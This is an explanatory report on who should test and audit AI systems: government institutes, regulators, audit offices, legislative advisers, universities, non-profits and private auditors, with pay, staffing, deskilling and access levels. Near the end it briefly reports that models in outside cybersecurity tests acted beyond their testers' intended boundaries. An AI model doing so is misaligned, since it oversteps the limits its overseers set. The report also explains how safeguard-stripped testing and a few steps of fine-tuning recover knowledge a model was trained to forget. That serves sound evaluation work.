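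None of this work rests on legal powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will hand over a model, disclose an incident, or act when AISI's assessment of a danger differs from its own. The committee also found that nobody in government has adequate powers to halt a release. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), AISI also lost its early access to new American models for 17 days that autumn.

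The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that the voluntary approach was failing to properly assure that AI systems were safe. The institute called for statutory powers and for more tests of AI in particular settings, done together with the regulators of those sectors. In October 2026 ministers promised stronger protection against AI threats, but the institute's Nuala Polo found "no new regulatory power, no timetable" in the plans, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

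AISI has grown quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, counted just over 30 technical researchers, and AISI now has more than 100, besides its policy and operations staff. Its money is harder to pin down, because the published figures measure different things:

- **£66 million** is one financial year's funding, according to the AI Security Institute's description of itself.
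- **£240 million** is what the government gave AISI in 2025, according to an opinion piece in Mint. At £66 million a year it would last a little over three and a half years, so it is probably a settlement for several years.
- **£360 million** is the government backing that the New York Times profile reports, with no period stated. It equals about five and a half years at the current rate.
- **£120 million** is the additional investment in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published that October, again with no period stated.

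The profile's £360 million cannot be the sum of the £240 million and the £120 million, because the profile appeared five months before the Treasury announced the extra money. The annual figure of £66 million is the right one for comparisons. It fits an Associated Press report, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which says that CAISI, the American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The new money would raise AISI's yearly budget by about 60% if spread over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one.

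### Technical units that serve regulators

A regulator can demand records that AISI has to ask for, but it needs staff who can understand them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened in Seville in April 2023 with a planned staff of about thirty. It belongs to the European Commission's research service and helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. ECAT can't order companies to do anything, but the Commission can demand data from any platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, require an explanation of its algorithms, inspect its premises and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

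In April 2024 TikTok was offering French and Spanish users an app, TikTok Lite, that rewarded them for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission feared that the rewards were addictive, especially for children, so it opened a case and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok stopped the scheme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU. A testing institute without legal powers could have published a critical report, but it could not have threatened a suspension.

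The TikTok case is better evidence of the Commission's powers than of ECAT's skill. It was largely about TikTok's failure to produce a required risk assessment before the launch, which the Commission could notice without any knowledge of algorithms. The Commission also rarely reveals which of its experts did what, so outsiders cannot tell how much ECAT contributed.

In 2020 France created PEReN, a centre of expertise in digital regulation with around twenty staff, most of them data scientists. PEReN cannot impose penalties itself, but it lends its staff to authorities that can, including the competition authority, the data protection authority CNIL and the media regulator Arcom. A dozen authorities can together keep a good specialist in recommendation algorithms busy, even if each needs one only twice a year.

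PEReN's clearest result concerns age checks. France wanted pornography sites to exclude children without learning who their adult visitors were. In 2022 PEReN, CNIL and a cryptographer at the École polytechnique built a working prototype in which the site learns only that a visitor is over 18, and the body that vouches for the visitor's age does not learn which site they are visiting. Arcom's 2024 technical standard requires such sites to offer at least one age check that protects visitors in both ways. The prototype made it hard for the industry to claim that privacy and age checks were incompatible, though it did not prove that teenagers would be unable to get round the check.

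Units like these examine what the law assigns them. ECAT works on platforms, while another part of the Commission, the AI Office, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. PEReN answers to ministries, so it is an awkward choice for examining their own systems.

### A public audit office: the Netherlands Court of Audit

Most countries already have an institution that audits government spending and reports to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, has a few hundred staff and a legal right to central government's records. Its board members serve until retirement, so a minister who dislikes a report cannot replace them. The Court cannot order changes and relies on parliament to press for them.

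In 2021 the Court published a framework for auditing algorithms. It covers five areas: who is responsible for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, the security of the computer systems, and ethics, which includes discrimination. The following year its auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms in government use, including one that police used to predict where crime would occur, one that checked passport photographs and one that helped assess applications for rent benefit. The auditors compared documents, data and working practices with the requirements in each area.

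Three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their prediction system for bias. The office responsible for passport photographs had bought its algorithm from outside and could not itself verify that it judged the photographs correctly. A good register would expose this kind of dependence, but here an outside body with a right to the records had to find it.

The auditors chose the nine systems for their effect on citizens and for variety, so three out of nine can't be read as a pass rate for the Dutch government. The Court later looked at the whole field in less depth, and reported in October 2024 that 70 government organisations were using or trying out 433 AI systems. The organisations had assessed the risks of fewer than half, and only about 5% were in the public register of government algorithms. These figures came from the organisations' own answers,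 so they omit systems that officials had forgotten or did not think of as AI.

An audit office is much better suited than AISI to checking the hypothetical benefits agency. It has a legal right of entry, already understands public administration, and can begin without any company's permission. But its right of entry does not extend beyond government. If a consultancy owns the agency's fraud-scoring model and keeps it secret, the auditors may be able to report only that the agency signed a bad contract.

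### A legislature's own experts: the Office of Technology Assessment

Legislators often have to decide on a technology before there is anything to audit. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that members would not depend on the president's officials or lobbyists for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, governed it. By the 1990s it had around 140 permanent staff and cost about $20 million a year.

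Each OTA study began when a congressional committee requested it and the board approved it. OTA's staff then assembled a panel of specialists and people with a stake in the subject, wrote a draft and sent it to outside reviewers. The final report set out options and the likely results of each, and left the choice to Congress. OTA completed around 750 studies this way.

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more widely on government employees, and a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the tests worked. OTA reviewed the research and found some evidence that they did better than chance in investigations of specific crimes, but very little support for using them to screen employees in general. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the tests. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, so OTA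 can claim only part of the credit, but it had given legislators of both parties the same account of the evidence.

The Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and wanted to begin with Congress itself. OTA was small and had little voter support. Its studies often took two years, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Critics also argued that universities and other congressional agencies could do the work, and some conservatives had distrusted OTA since its sceptical reports on Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. Congress stopped funding OTA, which closed in September 1995.

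OTA's reports survive online, but Congress lost the staff who wrote them and could explain a finding to a committee at short notice. It also lost a governing board that made it hard for either party to dismiss the results as the other side's work. It is difficult to name a particular law that turned out worse, because legislators had other sources and nobody knows what OTA would have told them about the internet or social media. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, set up a science and technology team that now does much of the same work. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive OTA by funding it again.

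The complaint about speed is the most relevant to AI, because a frontier model can be released, replaced and withdrawn within two years. A new office of this kind would need to produce short briefings as well as full studies, and it might also need a budget guaranteed for longer than one parliamentary term.

### Universities and non-profit evaluators

University researchers have no special powers, but they can sometimes check AI systems without them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. None of the products misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

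Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test after the companies had responded. All three companies had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. They also tested Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, neither of which the original study had named, and both had error rates above 20% for the same group. Publicity therefore probably caused much of the improvement, though companies updating their software at different times could produce a similar pattern.

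Universities are good at inventing tests of AI systems but less good at running them every month for ten years, because academic careers depend on new findings and doctoral students leave. A non-profit can make repeated testing its main work. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, became independent at the end of 2023 and has a few dozen staff. It measures what frontier models can do without help, is funded mostly by donations and does not charge AI companies for evaluations.

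METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The experiment was small and used tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date, but it still gives anyone assessing an AI system a good reason to measure its benefits rather than ask staff to estimate them.

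METR has no more legal power than a university. When it published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that it had needed approval of the text from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff. Donors can also withdraw their funding, and a non-profit cannot appeal to a parliament if they do.

### Should the checkers be public or private?

All the bodies described so far rely on public money or donations. In many other industries, private firms do most of the checking, paid by the companies they check. Two papers draw on this experience but reach different conclusions about AI.

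*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, including those for aircraft certification, medical software approval, nuclear power plant cybersecurity, radio device authorisation and company accounts. It divides each audit into three steps (designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and examines who performs each.

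Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, a company's claims were expensive to check, the risks were poorly understood, and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. Aviation meets all four conditions, and public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. Public involvement also tended to be higher where a few companies dominated the market.

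Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure. A government should first use the four conditions to judge how critical an audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. If not, the work can go to whoever has, or can most easily acquire, the staff, skills and access. For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the safety tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could check a company's management and security, and run black-box tests, in which the tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. In what they call a rough first estimate, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

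The procedure is sensible, but the nine cases cannot show that it works. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded who does the auditing but did not measure whether the audits succeed. They assume that a system works well when the auditor's strengths match the conditions of the industry. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they estimate public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News search results.

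Aviation also provides a counterexample, in which heavy formal involvement by a public regulator hid a shortage of public expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX but delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a flight-control system that the regulator poorly understood pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

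The better argument for public testing is that some tests require knowledge that governments have good reasons not to share with a commercial firm. Someone checking whether a model gives useful advice on making anthrax, for example, needs to know what useful advice would look like. AISI works with the intelligence services and can consult people who have such knowledge.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They want these auditors to see confidential records, interview staff and examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally before release. In their view, a market of auditors would spare the public from "relying entirely on governments" for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Different audits would carry one of four assurance levels:

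| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less trust in its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
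| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels would be useful whoever does the auditing, because a reader could tell a weekend of outside testing from a long examination with access to staff and records. But ruling out deception, the strongest assurance in the scheme, is still a research goal. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, some of which would probably do or sell this kind of work. That is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though not to reject the argument, and listed authors did not have to endorse every claim.

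AISI roughly tripled its technical staff in about two years and published on Mythos within a week, which is evidence against the general claim that governments are too slow or too unskilled. Governments can build this capacity if they pay for it, but most have not. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that many British regulators lack technical AI expertise, resources and powers, and CAISSI has had to manage on an eighth of AISI's budget.

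Private auditing has a long but mixed record in finance. After the energy company Enron passed its audits and then collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The accounting board's inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support some part of the auditor's opinion. They deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate across all audits is presumably lower. Even so, well-paid firms working to detailed standards still make many serious mistakes after two decades of supervision, and AI auditors would begin with much vaguer standards.

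The most informative evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

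The auditors were private in both groups, so the difference can be explained by who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, but not by ownership. The result may not carry over fully to AI, since repeating a chimney measurement is much easier than repeating a months-long examination of a model. But it suggests that a government should settle those three questions before it argues about who owns the auditing firm.

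The two papers, which share an author, Robert Trager, also agree more than their titles suggest. Stein and colleagues want private firms to do a good part of the work, and Brundage and colleagues want a government to approve the standards. AISI already combines public and private work, since the notice on Find a Tender sought an outside partner for research and evaluations. The papers still disagree mainly about who should run the deepest tests of the most dangerous abilities, and on this question Stein and colleagues have the better case. Whoever supervises private auditors must be able to repeat some of their tests, and people who never test a model soon lose the ability to tell a good test from a poor one.

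Governments also have a commercial motive that calls for caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British audit firms grow by maintaining its free testing software, Inspect, as a common standard and by setting requirements for certifying them. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030. Common tools and certificates would make audits easier to compare. But a body that promotes an industry will find it harder to announce that the industry's work is poor, so AISI should probably not both promote audit firms and judge their work.

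### Matching tasks to institutions

| Task | Best placed to do it | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities | Government testing institute | It can combine technical skill with secret knowledge | Needs the company's consent unless the law says otherwise |
| Establish whether a company has broken a rule | Regulator with a technical unit | It can demand records and impose penalties | Looks only where its law applies |
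| Examine the government's own systems | Public audit office | It has a right to the records and security from ministers | May be unable to see inside a supplier's product |
| Explain a technology before legislators vote | Legislature's advisory office | Both parties can help govern it | Slow, and easy to close |
| Discover a kind of failure that nobody has looked for | University | Researchers choose their own questions | Seldom repeats a test for long |
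| Track and compare models over several years | Non-profit evaluator | It can specialise and publish quickly | Depends on donors and on access from companies |
| Check routine compliance with a settled standard | Private auditors, assigned and supervised publicly | They can expand as the number of audits grows | Tend to please whoever chooses and pays them |

No institution in the table could do all the work listed there. AISI does not concentrate on bias, and the Dutch auditors cannot demand a frontier model from its developer. Having several bodies also protects against the loss of one. A legislature can quickly close an office after an election, as happened to OTA, and a working institute can lose its usual access, as AISI did for 17 days. If a non-profit and a government institute have both tested a model, neither can quietly drop an unwelcome result that the other has also found.

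The drawback is that each body needs some of the same rare people. Britain set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024, with AISI, the intelligence agency GCHQ and two universities among its partners (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). The 2026 Budget added a biosecurity laboratory, a centre for finding vulnerabilities in important computer systems and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), a £40 million unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control. All of these bodies will want people who understand both AI and security.

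A single body can also spread its people too thinly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Two weeks after they wrote, the prime minister offered AISI's expertise to other countries and gave the institute the task of drafting international standards.

Suppose a country has 60 people who can design and interpret a serious test of an AI system. Dividing them equally among twelve regulators would give each regulator a team of five. A team that needs a security specialist, a statistician and someone who knows how to run large models would have only two other members, and one resignation could leave it without a skill it needs every week. A single institute with all 60 would have a strong group, but one minister could silence them, and nobody outside would be able to repeat their work.

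A better division might put 35 or 40 of them in a shared pool that lends people to regulators and the audit office, as PEReN does. Each regulator would keep one or two people who know enough to ask for the right help and question the answer. The rest would work in universities and at least one non-profit, on grants that last longer than a parliamentary term, using the same free software as the pool so that each group could rerun the other's tests. A smaller country with only ten such people should probably begin with its audit office, which already has legal access to the government's systems. A new testing institute could spend its first years asking foreign companies for models.

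## Recruiting and keeping people with the skills

The specialists whom AI companies compete for are only some of the people a checking team needs. If an audit office examined the invented benefits agency's fraud score, the work would call for eight skills:

| Skill | What it contributes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Gets the model running and feeds it test cases | The team reports a bug in its own software as a fault in the score |
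| Experimental design and statistics | Decides which cases to test and how many, and how far chance could explain the result | A pattern in 30 files makes headlines, then vanishes in the next 300 |
| Security | Looks for ways to manipulate the score, and protects claimants' data | Fraudsters learn which answers avoid a flag |
| Subject knowledge | Recognises that people fleeing violent partners move house often | The team counts a wrong accusation as a correct one |
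| Investigation and records work | Finds old versions, complaints and emails, and interviews staff | Nobody learns that managers knew of the fault two years ago |
| Law | Establishes which records the team may demand and what it may publish | The supplier's lawyers delay the report |
| Procurement | Reads the contract and writes inspection rights into the next one | The agency has to pay the supplier for permission to test |
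| Clear writing | Explains the finding and its uncertainty to ministers and claimants | The people who could act misread it |

The subject knowledge a team needs depends on the system it is testing. A team testing whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons needs a biologist who can tell a working recipe from one that only looks plausible. One person can have two of these skills, but statistics and machine-learning engineering overlap less than you might expect from job titles. For example, an engineer may run 10,000 test cases overnight without noticing that they all come from one city.

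### Bodies that buy more than they build

British nuclear regulators use the term "intelligent customer" for a buyer that knows enough to stay in control of what it buys. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, defines this as being able to recognise when outside work is needed, specify the work, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result.

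A nuclear operator may hire contractors to write its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. Its own staff must know enough to check the contractor's data and assumptions, challenge the conclusions and take the lead in presenting the case to the regulator, even if they could not do the detailed analysis themselves. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers direct employment generally the most secure way to keep this knowledge, though it accepts contractors who work under the operator's own training and procedures. It says decisions about contractors contributed directly to events including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

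The benefits agency would fail this standard on its fraud score. The agency might need only a statistician and an experienced caseworker to meet it. They could not rebuild the score themselves, but they could ask the consultancy how often it wrongly flags people who have moved twice in a year, and reject an answer based only on cases already proved to be fraud. Nuclear operators have a stronger reason to keep such people, because their licences require adequate staff and inspectors ask how they chose each contractor. Few agencies that buy AI have to answer such questions.

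### Competing with industry pay

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance". The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 recruitment notice, gives the full scale:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary within it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 |
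| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 |

The allowance makes up almost half of pay at the highest level. AISI makes a pension contribution of 28.97% on base salary only, so the allowance costs less than an equal rise in base salary.

Other public employers in the same field pay very different amounts. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a researcher in AI security, well below what AISI pays at its lowest technical level. But a permanent post there researching language models paid £96,000 to £115,000, according to its job listings.

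No public pay scale comes near the top of the industry. The profile in The Indian Express reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that AISI pays everyone below senior leaders at most about $195,000. A $2 million package would be about ten times that. The comparison is rough because industry packages usually include company shares, which can lose value, and most engineers never get such an offer. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian committee that governments could not easily correct the imbalance and should probably begin by regulating the companies more seriously.

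AISI instead offers things that money does not easily buy, such as early access to several companies' models, a direct line to the prime minister's office and research without product deadlines. These attract people who already want to do this work. Such offers are less useful to an audit office that needs to hire someone to examine rent-benefit software.

Slow hiring can lose candidates who would have accepted the pay. AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces fair recruitment to government jobs, that the people it wanted normally start a new job within a week of applying. The law usually requires open competition but allows exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two bodies tried out "Class Approvals". The Commission approved a small number of hires in advance, with conditions on the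 type of role and the interviews each candidate had to pass. It monitored the results, then raised the number allowed. It also publishes the senior appointments made this way and has since extended the method to other organisations.

Exceptions already accounted for 4,498 of the 60,544 civil service appointments in 2024–25, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report. The danger is that managers hire people they know. Technical candidates at the AI Security Institute therefore face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page.

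Security clearance is harder to speed up. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but the common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that these rules can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. Rigid promotion structures also frustrate staff.

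### Tours of duty and how long people stay

On a fixed "tour of duty", a specialist gives up industry pay for a limited time. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) should recruit this way and would need more money to do so. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports that a bill before Congress would double the centre's $10 million budget, and that the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

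An AISI advertisement for cybersecurity researchers, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, asks applicants to stay at least 24 months. Gould (2025), then a minister, explained in the parliamentary answer *Civil Servants* that British ministers can bring in specialists without competition for no more than two years.

There seem to be no published figures for how long technical staff stay at the AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart. AISI's leadership has changed quickly, with an interim director in May 2026 and two directors by November. AISI listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June and as the former chief scientist on its careers page by November. But a few senior departures are poor evidence of how long the other hundred staff stay. An institute that asks people to work for a fraction of their market pay should publish the average stay.

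Other arrangements spread the cost or the risk:

- A secondment lets an employer lend someone and take her back. It suits a short need, but the lender can recall her at a bad moment. ONR expects nuclear operators to prevent seconded staff from returning to a parent company unless arrangements for continuity are in place.
- A fellowship brings in somebody early in a career, often for a year. It is cheap and a good way to find future staff, though a fellow may leave just as she becomes useful.
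- A joint university post lets a researcher keep her students and academic career while she works part-time for the checker. American law also lets academics serve in a federal agency for two years, extendable to four, without giving up their university jobs.

People who move between AI companies and the organizations that check them bring conflicts of interest as well as skills, so the terms of any of these posts have to deal with both.

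### A twelve-person unit

Suppose a national audit office sets up a unit to examine AI systems across government. The budget below uses the AI Security Institute (AISI) pay scale for technical staff. The head's pay falls within the £100,000 to £162,500 range in AISI's *Director AISI* notice, and most of the other non-technical salaries fall within the £40,415 to £48,620 range in its *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* notice. The lawyer's salary is an assumption.

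| Role or cost | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Head of unit | £130,000 |
| Lead machine-learning engineer (level 6) | £130,000 |
| Machine-learning engineer (level 4) | £90,000 |
| Junior machine-learning engineer (level 3) | £70,000 |
| Lead statistician (level 5) | £110,000 |
| Data analyst (level 3) | £70,000 |
| Security specialist (level 5) | £110,000 |
| Welfare specialist | £48,000 |
| Investigator | £48,000 |
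| Lawyer | £65,000 |
| Procurement specialist | £48,000 |
| Writer and editor | £44,000 |
| **Total pay** | **£963,000** |
| Employer's pension contributions | £205,000 |
| Employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax | £135,000 |
| Recruitment, training, clearance and office costs (assumed) | £200,000 |
| **Total before computing** | **about £1.5 million** |

The whole unit would cost about 2% of AISI's yearly funding, or roughly as much as one $2 million industry pay package.

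An audit office should hire the unit's lead statistician first. She can start on records that the office already has a right to see and stop the unit from promising tests that could not answer the question. The office should hire the lead machine-learning engineer second, partly because nobody else there could interview the other engineers. The third hire should be the welfare specialist, ideally someone who has represented claimants in appeals. The statistician can draw a random sample of the people the score flagged, and the engineer can rerun the score, but only somebody who knows the benefit rules can decide which flags were wrong. The office can lend the unit managers, lawyers, investigators and writers from its existing staff for the first six months.

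If all twelve people came on two-year tours, six would leave in an average year. If each departure meant six months of lost work while the post was empty and the newcomer learned, the unit would lose three person-years annually, a quarter of its capacity. If only the three engineers and the security specialist were on tours, it would lose one person-year. The permanent staff could also keep the records and contacts that people on two-year tours take with them when they leave.

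The pay gap inside the unit could cause trouble. A welfare specialist on £48,000 may have to tell an engineer on £130,000 that his test measures the wrong thing. The head has to make sure the better-paid person does not win such disagreements automatically.

### Does working with AI wear skills away?

A small unit will want AI tools to write code, sort documents and grade test answers. Two studies are often cited as evidence that such tools make people worse at their jobs.

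The first concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

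This was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, and mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

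Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. Doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software and 30.0% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but showed no clear lasting gain. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after it was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

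A three-year Japanese study also found no decline, but developers of the software were on the research team, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial about the study.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Doctors who expect the software to catch growths may look less carefully on days when it is off, then return to looking carefully once it is permanently removed.

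The second study, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), concerns learning. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult a chatbot able to write the full answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The paper gives the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap was largest on debugging, the ability to tell when code is wrong and why. Both authors have ties to Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result runs against the company's commercial interest.

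How people used the chatbot seemed to affect how much they learned. Four participants who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But the participants chose their own methods, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The study also tested people straight after the tasks, so it cannot show what they would have remembered a month later.

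Neither study included auditors. The Polish result is a reason to worry about an auditor who reads hundreds of chatbot transcripts, because she too is watching for rare faults and may relax when software flags them for her. The programming result applies best to a junior engineer who is learning the unit's testing software, and in three years the unit will depend on her ability to spot wrong code. That result is about failing to gain a skill, so it is not evidence that her experienced colleagues will lose theirs.

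### Getting the benefit of AI tools

AI also improves people's performance, at least while they have the tools. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Shen and Tamkin cite research at large software companies in which AI completions raised programmers' output by about a quarter. The same gain for the unit's three engineers and its security specialist would add about as much output as one extra engineer. If all four worked without AI for one day a month, the unit would lose about a twentieth of that gain. But METR's programmers were slower with AI, so the unit should measure its own gain.

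The unit should use AI tools but make junior staff explain any AI-written code before it goes into a test. A person should also grade a random sample of answers before seeing the software's grades.

A manager who looks only at output may miss a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data show how people apply skills they already have much better than whether they are forming new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. These signs should prompt a closer look:

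- Only one person can rerun last year's main test.
- Staff cannot explain why a contractor tested 500 cases and not 50.
- Nobody has sent back a contractor's report, or overruled an AI tool's grading, for a year.
- The team asks the provider what its own results mean.
- Posts stay empty for more than six months, or each person who leaves has a less experienced replacement.
- Staff working without AI find fewer planted errors than they did a year earlier.

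Planting errors is the most direct test, but somebody has to supervise it. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, roughly a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Results can also mislead when the number of planted errors is small. If the team found 16 of 20 last year and 13 of 20 this year, chance could easily explain the difference, so the manager should repeat the test with more errors before judging anyone's skill.

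## Getting access to systems, records and data

The audit office's new unit can start on the fraud score at once, because the law entitles it to the agency's records. Most checkers have no such right. They have to persuade the provider, rely on a statute, negotiate access in a contract, or work with what they can collect without asking. Their means of access largely determines how much of the system they can examine, which limits the questions they can answer.

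### Levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the usual scheme in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). White-box access goes beyond the inputs and outputs of a black-box test. It opens the model's internals, including its weights, and lets the tester retrain it. They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documents and internal test results that surround the model. It helps to divide the black-box end further, which gives five levels:

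| Level | What the tester gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product, on a customer's terms | Does the chatbot give wrong benefit advice today? | Will next month's version do the same? |
| Black-box testing | Many queries to one fixed version, sometimes before release | How often does it go wrong on this kind of question? | Why does it go wrong? |
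| Safeguards removed | The same, with refusals and filters switched off | What could the model do for someone who got round the safeguards? | How hard is it to get round them? |
| White-box testing | Weights and internals, with permission to retrain | Does the model still hold knowledge that it refuses to give? | How did it acquire that knowledge? |
| Company records | Training data, code, logs, internal tests, interviews | Did the company know about a fault, and what did it do? | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

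Readers often misunderstand results from the third level. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cybersecurity tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability, so the results don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves. In such tests by two outside partners, models also acted beyond the boundaries the testers intended. Anyone who asks for a model with lowered safeguards therefore needs a secure place to run it.

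A black-box tester, who can only query a model, can miss dangerous knowledge that further training would reveal. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Zora Che and colleagues, examined models that researchers had trained to forget such knowledge and found that as few as 16 steps of further training could bring it back. A black-box tester would not have elicited the knowledge and might have concluded that it was gone.

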